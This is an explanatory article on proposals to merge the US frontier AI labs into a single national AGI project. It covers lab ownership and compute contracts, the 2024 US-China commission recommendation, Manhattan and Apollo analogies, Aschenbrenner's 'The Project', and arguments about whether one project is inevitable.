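# Proposals to merge US frontier AI labs into one national AGI project

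## What would it mean to merge the frontier labs?

A merger of the US frontier AI labs would combine the companies that train the country's most capable AI models into a single project under one management. The purpose would be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive work, and in most versions to do so before China does. People usually discuss the idea as "a Manhattan Project for AI", after the program that made the first atomic bombs. A congressional commission used that comparison in November 2024 when it urged Congress to fund an AGI program. The Department of Energy, which now runs a research program named the Genesis Mission, has used it too. The comparison is loose, because a government could fund AI, direct it and even own it while the labs stayed as separate as they are today.

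### The labs and their owners

As of December 2026, five American companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The cutoff is imprecise, since other companies, such as Amazon, also train their own models.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. When this arrangement took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held only 26% of the shares. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those percentages have probably shrunk. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from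 Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. New shares on that scale would by themselves cut a 26% stake to about 23%. In November, Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported a valuation about 50% higher than the $840 billion implied by the earlier investment.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to the prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through one special share held by a company of theirs. That company is projected to have 50.1% of the votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%,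 Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders meant to hold it to its mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the arrangement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, with the trust taking charge only once enough founders have left.

The other three labs sit inside larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but Musk still has 84% of the votes, according to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (2026). SpaceX renamed its AI arm SpaceXAI in July, as PCWPlus.hu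 reported in *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi* (2026). SpaceX may soon merge again, with Musk's carmaker Tesla. Rao and Hoffman's *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (2026) described the talks in October. That deal would create a company worth about $3 trillion but leave the number of frontier labs at five, because Tesla is not one of them.

About twenty people control the five labs, counting OpenAI's eight Foundation directors. A voluntary merger of all five would depend first on them, and then on regulators, courts and other shareholders.

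### Who supplies the compute

A lab does not necessarily own its compute, the computing power that trains and runs its models. Google, Meta and SpaceX own much of theirs, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the machines. It also agreed to pay SpaceX, which sells a competing model, $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its supercomputers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Counts of Anthropic's total obligations vary. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, while Mowshowitz put compute commitments at roughly $800 billion; leases may be only part of the larger sum.

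Microsoft has long been OpenAI's biggest supplier of computing. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue. Most of that presumably paid for computing. OpenAI's February investment round came with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia hardware for inference (running finished models for users).

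Investment and chip supply already link the frontier labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it chips, resells its models and competes with it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A government that bought Anthropic outright would acquire many leases, while many of the machines would remain with Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

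### What a lab consists of, and what counts as one project

Apart from its shareholders and contracts, a lab consists of compute, staff, methods, data and weights. The staff are researchers and engineers, who could not fully write down some of what they know. The methods are the code and training recipes, many of them secret. The data include text, computer code and images from the internet and licensed collections, along with examples that experts or other models have produced. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

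Labs make weights in stages, starting with pre-training. The lab feeds a model an enormous body of text and other data, and the model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next fragment. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the fragment that came next would have been more probable. After trillions of predictions, the lab has a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. The lab then turns the base model into a product by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For example, Musk wrote in a May 2026 post, reproduced by PCWPlus.hu, that the new foundation model for Grok, his company's chatbot, had finished training, that fine-tuning was under way, and that reinforcement learning would start in a few days.

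Tom Davidson, a researcher who writes on how AI could concentrate power, uses "centralised" to mean that only one project does pre-training. Rules that enforce safe practice would not count as centralization under this definition, nor would a licensing office that decides who may start a new training run, because several projects could still operate under the same rules.

Davidson's test sensibly counts projects by pre-training, because few organizations can afford frontier pre-training and everything a lab sells is built on it. But the test gives an odd result if the government pre-trains a single base model and gives it to five companies that each do their own reinforcement learning. This would count as one project, even though customers could still choose among five competing products. The case matters more as labs put more of their compute into the later stages of training.

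Centralization in this sense is also not quite the same as a merger, which here means joining several labs' frontier training into one project under one management, whoever owns it. If Washington licensed OpenAI and closed the other four labs, the country would have a centralized project without a merger. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would still leave four projects.

### Four ideas under one name

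In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) proposed three defining features of such a project. The US government starts it, private AI resources such as compute are consolidated, and spending on compute reaches a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon program. They left open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on private companies, and they did not include ownership in their list. For the question of merger, it is useful to separate funding, control, ownership and the joining of labs, because each can occur without the others.

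Funding is the most familiar form of government involvement, and it doesn't require labs to merge. In mid-2025 the Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the four kept competing. Through export rules, the government controls which foreign buyers may have Nvidia's best chips without owning the company or the chips. In 2025 it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel but left the managers in place, so it gained a stake without much control. Even full nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, could leave five state-owned labs racing one another. Labs can also merge without the government, as Google's two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, did in 2023 when Google put them under one management, reducing the number of frontier projects in the world by one.

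The proposed arrangements range from a contract to a seizure. At best, this range orders them by how much the government is involved, and more government involvement doesn't necessarily mean more consolidation.

| Arrangement | What happens | Number of separate frontier projects |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The government pays a lab for a model or a service | Unchanged |
| Partnership | Labs and agencies share computers, data or test results by agreement | Unchanged |
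| Equity stake | The government acquires shares in a lab | Unchanged |
| Joint venture | Several labs set up a company that they own together | Falls only if the parent labs stop their own frontier training |
| Merger | Several labs put their frontier training under one management | Falls |
| Seizure | The government takes over labs without their consent | Falls only if the government combines what it takes |

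A joint venture might or might not amount to a merger, depending on what its terms allow the parent labs to keep training. Labs could found one for a narrow purpose, such as safety testing or a shared data center, and keep their best researchers and largest training runs for themselves. Government equity stakes would not by themselves change which lab trains which models, but a government with enough votes in two labs could tell them to combine.

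Plans for a national project tend to give little detail on how the labs would be merged. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "US National Project" scenario in which the government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a global halt instead, and they consider the project unacceptably dangerous. They list how it would bring in the other developers, at home or abroad, among the questions that still need research.

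### What the Manhattan Project did

The original Manhattan Project offers less guidance on merging labs than its name suggests. The Army ran the project through the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Corps of Engineers set up in August 1942. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command in September and hired private contractors to build and run the plants. DuPont built and operated the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Tennessee Eastman ran a plant that separated uranium with magnets, and Union Carbide ran another that pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer and his staff designed the bombs. Most members of Congress voted on the funding without knowing what it was for. The War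 Department hid the cost in larger appropriations, and officials briefed only a handful of congressional leaders in 1944. Most members learned about the bomb at the same time as the public, in August 1945.

At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP, which Berg and Ho translate into some $122 billion a year for the 2025 economy. NASA's spending at the height of Apollo was about 0.8%, or $244 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed the sale of 1.127 billion new shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, and placed another $26 billion of stock privately at the same time. One lab therefore raised nearly the cost of a peak Manhattan year in one week, though the comparison is rough because a company does not raise that much every year. Lack of money is a weaker reason for a government project than it was in 1942, when only a state could find such sums. A government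 would mostly add authority. It could give the project priority for power and chips, impose secrecy, and make rivals work together.

The Manhattan Project offers almost no precedent for merging competitors, because no company made plutonium or atomic bombs in 1942. The project did pool people, moving physicists from universities to Chicago and then Los Alamos, but it built new sites and gave each contractor a different job. NASA did much the same with Apollo. It hired Boeing, North American Aviation, Douglas and Grumman to make different parts of one vehicle, and the four remained separate companies. An AI project that closely followed this model would be a new government laboratory with the existing firms as suppliers. If those firms kept training their own frontier models, the number of frontier projects would rise from five to six.

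The railroads are a closer American precedent for combining active competitors. Woodrow Wilson took control of them in December 1917, after competing lines had failed to move wartime freight, and a federal agency ran them as one system until March 1920. The railroad companies still owned their tracks and trains, and the government paid to use them.

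## What did the US-China commission recommend in 2024?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for an AGI program. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its 12 members, who report to Congress each year and can only advise. All 12 voted for the 2024 report, which made 32 recommendations to Congress, according to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024). The AGI program came first on the report's list of ten priorities.

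### What the commission asked for

The commission asked Congress to set up and fund a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" across all cognitive domains that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The trade publication MeriTalk quoted the last phrase with "usurp" instead of "surpass", possibly because an early version contained the error.

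The commission's definition of AGI sets two different thresholds. A system that equaled an ordinary person at every task would meet the first but not the second. The difference would matter in a contract, because the government would have to decide when a company had delivered. The commission did not propose a test for AGI as unmistakable as the Manhattan Project's, which was the explosion in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

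The commission proposed two specific measures. Under the first, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, and an agency generally may not promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated. With multiyear authority, an agency could agree to buy computing from a cloud company for, say, five years. The company could then borrow against that agreement to build a data center or a power plant. Labs already sign private contracts of this kind, such as Anthropic's commitment to Amazon through 2036, but under this proposal the government would be the buyer.

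Under the other measure, the secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for orders. If a manufacturer of chips or electrical transformers could not fill all its orders on time, it would have to put DX orders ahead of commercial and lower-rated military ones. This could speed up construction considerably, but it would delay other buyers' orders. It would do little to settle competition among the labs, because the rating alone would not favor either OpenAI or Anthropic if both had DX orders for the same chips.

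The commission did not recommend merging the labs. It referred to "companies" in the plural and did not mention shared management, pooled weights or government ownership. Of the features that Berg and Ho proposed for an AI Manhattan Project, the recommendation clearly includes government initiation, but it does not call for consolidating private compute or specify a sum of money. It also does not specify which agency would run the program, when it should finish, or what safety tests a system would have to pass.

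Two commissioners gave more detail in a February 2025 interview with Axios. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said that the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. An administration could therefore push for a merger by offering very large contracts only to labs that agreed to combine, but that would be the administration's own idea. The commission's text would also allow five labs to each sign a contract and go on competing.

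### The evidence for a race with China

The commission wanted the United States to reach AGI before China. The evidence on how close China was, in the report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is less alarming than the recommendation. The commission judged the two countries "neck-and-neck" across critical technologies as a whole, with China clearly ahead in batteries and electric vehicles. In AI, it found that the United States led in models and total computing power, that the US and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips, and that the United States and China each had some advantages in data. China was making rapid advances, but the commission described its record across key aspects of AI competition as "mixed success".

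The chapter's history of Chinese technology policy gives the commission more support. China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national program called Project 596. Later state programs funded work that produced a quantum telephone network and Tianhe-1A, for a time the world's fastest supercomputer. This history shows that Beijing can concentrate money and scientists on a technology it wants, but it doesn't establish whether Beijing had chosen AGI as a target.

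Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed this the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the US build it. He pointed out that China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, a target close to ordinary market forecasts and far below what one would expect from a country planning on AGI. He also listed technical mistakes in the report, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in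 missiles that turned out not to exist.

Lovely showed that the public report did not support Helberg's claim but, as he acknowledged, he did not show that the claim was false. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT's release. The commission also received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex, so its members may have known more than they published.

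Kuiken's own argument, however, is based on precaution rather than secret evidence. He told Axios that he had urged the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. The argument has some force, because a large program takes years to build and a warning might come too late. But it would justify the same program whatever the evidence about China turned out to be. It also assumes that an unnecessary American program would do little harm beyond wasting money, although such a program could itself push China into racing.

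Two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones despite US limits on chip exports. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" for an administration considering tighter export controls. R1 showed that Chinese labs could follow closely behind the frontier, but it was weaker evidence of a state program to build AGI, because DeepSeek is a private company. Its founder has said, however, that AGI is its goal.

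*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a later paper for the commission by one of its policy analysts, complicates the idea of a race to AGI. Luong explains that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers in official documents to broadly capable AI, without equating it to human intelligence. According to Luong, China aims to lead through wide adoption in factories, logistics and robotics and through cheap open models, "not through a single breakthrough model". She leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adopted it because it lacks chips. By her figures, the largest American training run of 2025 used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, went further, telling a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers and that China's best models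 were several months or more behind.

A gap of several months is small, and Chinese plans could change quickly. Close competition between companies is a good reason to care about chip exports and the security of American labs. But it gives much less support to the idea that Beijing has started its own crash program, which most people would infer from a call for a new Manhattan Project.

### What happened to the recommendation

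As of December 2026, Congress has not created the program. It did carry out the commission's second-ranked recommendation of 2024 when it repealed the duty-free exemption for packages worth less than $800 in a July 2025 budget law. The closest it has come on AGI is a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 that told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and propose policy. The provision doesn't fund anyone to build AGI.

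By 2025 the commission had moved on to other priorities. Its leading proposal that year was a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its main technological goal was quantum computing. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) recommends that Congress adopt a "Quantum First" by 2030 goal, with significant funding and new laboratories. On AI chips, the commission wanted to track exported hardware and to let Chinese customers rent the most advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. It also classified one recommendation about competition in advanced technology, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerns AGI.

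USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on data and another on China's effort to control every layer of AI "from wafer to weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission wants independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and wants exporters of advanced chips to certify that their sales to China do not take manufacturing capacity that the US needs. It also proposes a national data initiative. None of these proposals is an AGI program. Kuiken, now the vice chair, told Reuters in August that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

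The commission has not withdrawn its 2024 proposal, and it may be silent about it only because it doesn't repeat its proposals every year. But the proposal has no visible sponsor in Congress with the votes to pass it. Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress and the president remained "far from consensus" in October on the government's role in AI. She proposed another bipartisan commission to work out that role.

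### Manhattan or Apollo?

The commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project has outlasted its proposal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and much of the criticism since then has been about the comparison.

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the research organization RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, also want a national AGI program, which they would model on Apollo. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that a secret military project would put power in a few hands and make the public suspicious of AI. They cite nuclear power as a warning. They count only 11 deaths from it in the United States over 70 years, yet it lost public trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also think the bomb is a poor analogy for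 AGI, because a bomb has one use and AGI would be valuable in countless fields. They therefore expect the country that applies AGI most widely to gain more than the country that merely builds it first.

Besides training a model, their program would help small businesses adopt AI, as agricultural extension offices once helped farmers adopt new methods, and would build applications for health care and education. It would pay for safety research, data collection and new power plants. It would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case the current one isn't the best route to AGI. A merger would do little for most of these goals, and funding neglected approaches would probably increase the number of serious projects.

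Chessen and Martell are persuasive about secrecy and trust, but they describe the Apollo program selectively. Apollo had a single goal and a deadline, and the United States undertook it to beat a rival. Much of what they propose looks more like the spread of electricity or the farm programs they mention than like a moon landing. One of their arguments against the Manhattan model also applies to their own plan. They warn that a race in data centers and energy would favor China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, but they also call for a rapid American expansion of energy to lead in AGI.

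In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons argues more generally that nuclear comparisons are steering AI policy in the wrong direction. She accepts that the comparison is useful in showing the danger of giving one person so much responsibility, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of a frontier lab can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a lab releasing a model to the public. A launch kills directly and within about half an hour, while the harm from a model comes after its release, when some users turn it to malicious ends.

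This difference depends on how the labs currently do business. A government project could keep its best model secret, which would make the comparison with the bomb more accurate. A full merger would also make Gibbons's worry about concentrated decisions more serious, because one chain of command would replace the several people who can release a frontier model.

The commissioners reply that their critics have misread the model. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and Apollo "were all contracts with industry". On that reading, the name "Manhattan Project" stands for urgency and scale, and the choice between the two programs hardly matters. The wording of the recommendation partly supports him, since it does not mention secrecy or military command, the features that Chessen and Martell most dislike. The only task it assigns to the Pentagon is issuing the priority rating.

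But Kuiken's summary leaves out ownership. Contractors ran the wartime plants, while the government owned the plants and the bombs. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post makes this point about the Energy Department's Genesis Mission and calls the US government today "a mere tenant" of the technology companies. The commission wants the United States to "acquire" AGI, but under ordinary contracts a company might own the weights and sell the government access to them. To own the weights, the government would have to write that into the contract.

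When asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it, and would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He acknowledged risks along the way. Schriver added that the administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation, and that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead. Both answers address who should own a system that can be controlled, but the owner's nationality would help little if nobody could control it.

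### Is AGI a task that money can finish?

Both comparisons assume that AGI resembles the bomb in 1942 or the moon landing in 1961, when scientists understood the main principles and a large budget could speed up the rest. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how to tell whether AI had reached that point, and they call the period after it a "runway". They argue that the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the work. By 1942, physicists could list the problems, such as separating uranium isotopes and shaping explosives, and assign teams to each.

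Levin and Maas describe this change in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. Extra money speeds up progress when the surface area is large, but is mostly wasted when it is small, because progress then depends on a few hard insights that have to come in order. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, misjudged this when it spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of what people would now call AGI. At the time, the field had only a primitive idea of what that would take.

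In 2020 Levin and Maas saw three possibilities. The field might need more basic research before it reached the runway. It might already be on the runway, if larger models trained on more data would be enough to reach AGI. Or there might never be a runway, because AGI would arrive suddenly through a single cheap discovery. They thought the first was most likely, and their main evidence was how investors behaved. No AI lab then had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that those companies would be spending far more on AGI if anyone had a convincing plan for it.

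By that test, the answer has changed. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would invest more than $400 billion in 2026, much of it in data centers, so it is hard to argue that investors see no use for large sums. The test is imperfect, because companies can profit from AI that falls well short of AGI and would build data centers for that reason alone.

Levin and Maas envisioned a government project with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones, more than any private company could muster. The Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, scaled to today's economy, would fall far short of that scale, at less than a third of what those four companies planned to invest. Ten times their investment would be about $4 trillion, roughly an eighth of US GDP. If AI is on the runway, private companies are already pursuing it quickly, and another Manhattan Project's worth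 of money would add to their effort without transforming it.

Levin and Maas also did not think that a sprint required a central laboratory. A state could support private companies, even secretly, and spread the work across many places, because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than experimental physics does. The case for a merger therefore needs another basis, and one possible basis is surface area. If the remaining work divides into known parts, a single management could assign them so that five labs don't each solve the same problems. But five labs following their own hunches may be more likely than one lab following a plan to find a new idea, if the work still depends on one.

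## What is "the Project" in Situational Awareness?

In June 2024, five months before the commission reported, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays, on his website. The chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading labs will merge into it, a step the commission left out. Aschenbrenner calls this government project "the Project".

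Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties at the time. According to Goldman's (2025) profile in Fortune magazine, he graduated from Columbia University at 19 at the top of his class, worked for the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until FTX collapsed, and joined OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on how to control AI much smarter than the people in charge of it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He replied that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the real cause was a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog essay that checks his forecasts, reports that he said his views on nationalizing AGI also came up in his exit discussions.

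Situational Awareness had an unusually wide readership. Investors and national security officials shared it, and Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media. An AI governance expert told Goldman that the series mostly restated what people inside the labs already believed. If so, it is good evidence of what insiders expected in 2024, but their agreement with it does little to support its forecast.

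Aschenbrenner started an investment fund at the same time. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and held stakes in chip and power companies, so he profits when other investors adopt his view of AI. But he put dates on his forecasts, so anyone can check them.

### The argument

Aschenbrenner's argument for the Project concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people in nearly every domain. He expects it to follow AGI quickly through an "intelligence explosion". Once AI systems can do AI research, he argues, a lab could run a hundred million copies and make a decade's progress in about a year.

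1. Superintelligence will decide military power. It will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and a lead of a few months could decide a war.
2. Private labs cannot keep it from spies. If stealing the weights became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, a company could probably not prevent the theft without help from American intelligence agencies.
3. No chief executive or nonprofit board should command it. Democratic governments control the armed forces, and superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon they had.
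4. Regulation is too slow. During an intelligence explosion the situation would change every week, and someone would have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence.
5. The state must therefore lead the work.

In Aschenbrenner's example of such a decision, safety tests on a new system look ambiguous, and the researchers want to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A regulator that spends years writing safety standards would be little help. He admits that a government project might also handle the choice badly, but thinks startups would do worse.

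Situational Awareness reads mostly as a case for the Project, which it calls the only sane option. But it insists that its main claim is "not normative, but descriptive": a government project is coming, whether or not it is a good idea. This forecast needs different support from a recommendation, because it depends mainly on officials reaching the same conclusions once AI becomes frightening enough. Even if all the premises are true, the Project might never happen because officials don't believe them or believe them too late. It could also happen if the premises are false but officials believe them anyway.

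Aschenbrenner supports that claim with two historical examples. In early 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The Manhattan Project started slowly too. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of government money, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Both examples show the US government acting late and then very fast. But Aschenbrenner picked them knowing how they ended. A fairer sample would include warnings that never led to a mobilization, such as those about climate change.

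Aschenbrenner supports his premise about command by appealing to Edmund Burke, the 18th-century conservative who trusted institutions that had lasted. Courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for two centuries. OpenAI's special governance failed its first test in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* replies that Burke also distrusted sudden, sweeping change, so a follower of his would rather improve the labs' governance and keep several firms working in parallel than rush their research into one chain of command. The objection is fair if there is time for gradual change, which Aschenbrenner denies.

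### How the labs would merge

Aschenbrenner doesn't rule out literal nationalization, with the military employing the researchers, but he expects a smoother process in which the Pentagon would deal with AI companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The big cloud companies, the labs and the government would set up a joint venture through defense contracts or a similar arrangement, and the labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge into it. The quotation marks are his, and he compares the agreement to the safety commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls this the largest peacetime nationalization in American history, but that is an overstatement, because private shareholders might well keep their companies.

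Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power and provide the oversight that the original Manhattan Project largely lacked. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials. The core research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Builders would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time.

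Situational Awareness proposes including allies in the Project, such as Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, and Japan and South Korea, which supply parts of the chip industry. The model for this alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

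Aschenbrenner expects the companies to return to civilian business once the dangerous period has passed, with military uses of AI reserved for the government. He compares this to Boeing, which built the B-47 and B-52 bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also points out that companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. By that standard, a project in which private companies help run the whole system would be unusually privatized.

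The chapter leaves out most of what would make this a merger, and Aschenbrenner calls the details "a story for another day". It does not settle who would own the weights, how the government would pay shareholders, or which lab's managers would be in charge. It also does not require the parent companies to stop their own frontier training, as a true merger would.

### From a government project to a single lab

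Aschenbrenner's claims about military power, spies, command and speed are reasons for the government to be deeply involved, but they don't show how many labs there should be.

His own comparison weakens his forecast, because Boeing and Lockheed Martin are rivals. Lockheed beat Boeing to the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and in 2025 Boeing won the contract for a newer fighter, the F-47. The Pentagon controls what both companies build for it and whom they may sell it to, but still makes them compete. One case does fit his forecast. In 2006 the two companies combined their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, with the Pentagon's support. For most of the next decade it was the only company that could launch the military's largest satellites. But Boeing and Lockheed combined these businesses because there was too little launch work for both, whereas AI labs have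 been raising tens of billions of dollars each.

A single chain of command doesn't require a single laboratory. Since 1952 the United States has had two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore. The government founded Livermore partly to compete with Los Alamos, and both ultimately answer to the president. Security may not require a single laboratory either. One site may be easier to guard than five, but the government could also guard all five.

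Aschenbrenner's better argument for merging the labs is that rival companies may each neglect safety for fear of falling behind. The West might need to give up part of its lead over China to solve a safety problem, and it can do so only if its labs slow down together. A merger would remove the rivalry, at least among the labs that joined. But a government strong enough to make five labs merge could probably also order all five to pause. Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that five companies can dispute or evade an order, while a single management can carry it out the same day. That advantage is real, but it is a much stronger reason to want a merger than to expect one.

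### Is a single project inevitable?

Others have argued that AGI development will end up in one project whatever anyone prefers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, answers three such arguments in an appendix.

One argument is based on economies of scale. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, and perhaps eventually only one will. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the number of projects depends on how revenue compares with cost. Suppose that staying at the frontier costs each project $100 billion a year and that customers spend a total of $300 billion a year. A lone project would make a profit of $200 billion. If a second entered and took half the market, each would still make $50 billion. Three projects would break even, and four would each lose $25 billion. In general, if projects split revenue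 equally, the most the market can support is total revenue divided by the cost of one project.

In this example, if costs rose tenfold to $1 trillion and revenue also rose tenfold, there would still be room for three. If revenue rose to just $1.5 trillion, there would be room for only one. High costs alone therefore do not lead to a monopoly.

But the equal split is a generous assumption. If most customers want the best model and the leader takes 80% of the original $300 billion, its rival gets $60 billion and loses $40 billion a year. Competition could also lower prices. If two equal rivals cut prices until total spending fell to $180 billion, each would take in $90 billion and lose money. Investors may cover such losses for years because they expect a larger market later, as they have for the frontier labs.

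Hadshar and Davidson also concede that a single project could be more efficient even when two would be profitable, because the second spends another $100 billion to serve the same customers. But they expect competition to produce more innovation, and antitrust law discourages monopolies. The possible waste matters more to a government than to a company. If chips and electricity were scarce in a national emergency, officials might see five overlapping training runs as a reason to merge the labs, even if all five were profitable.

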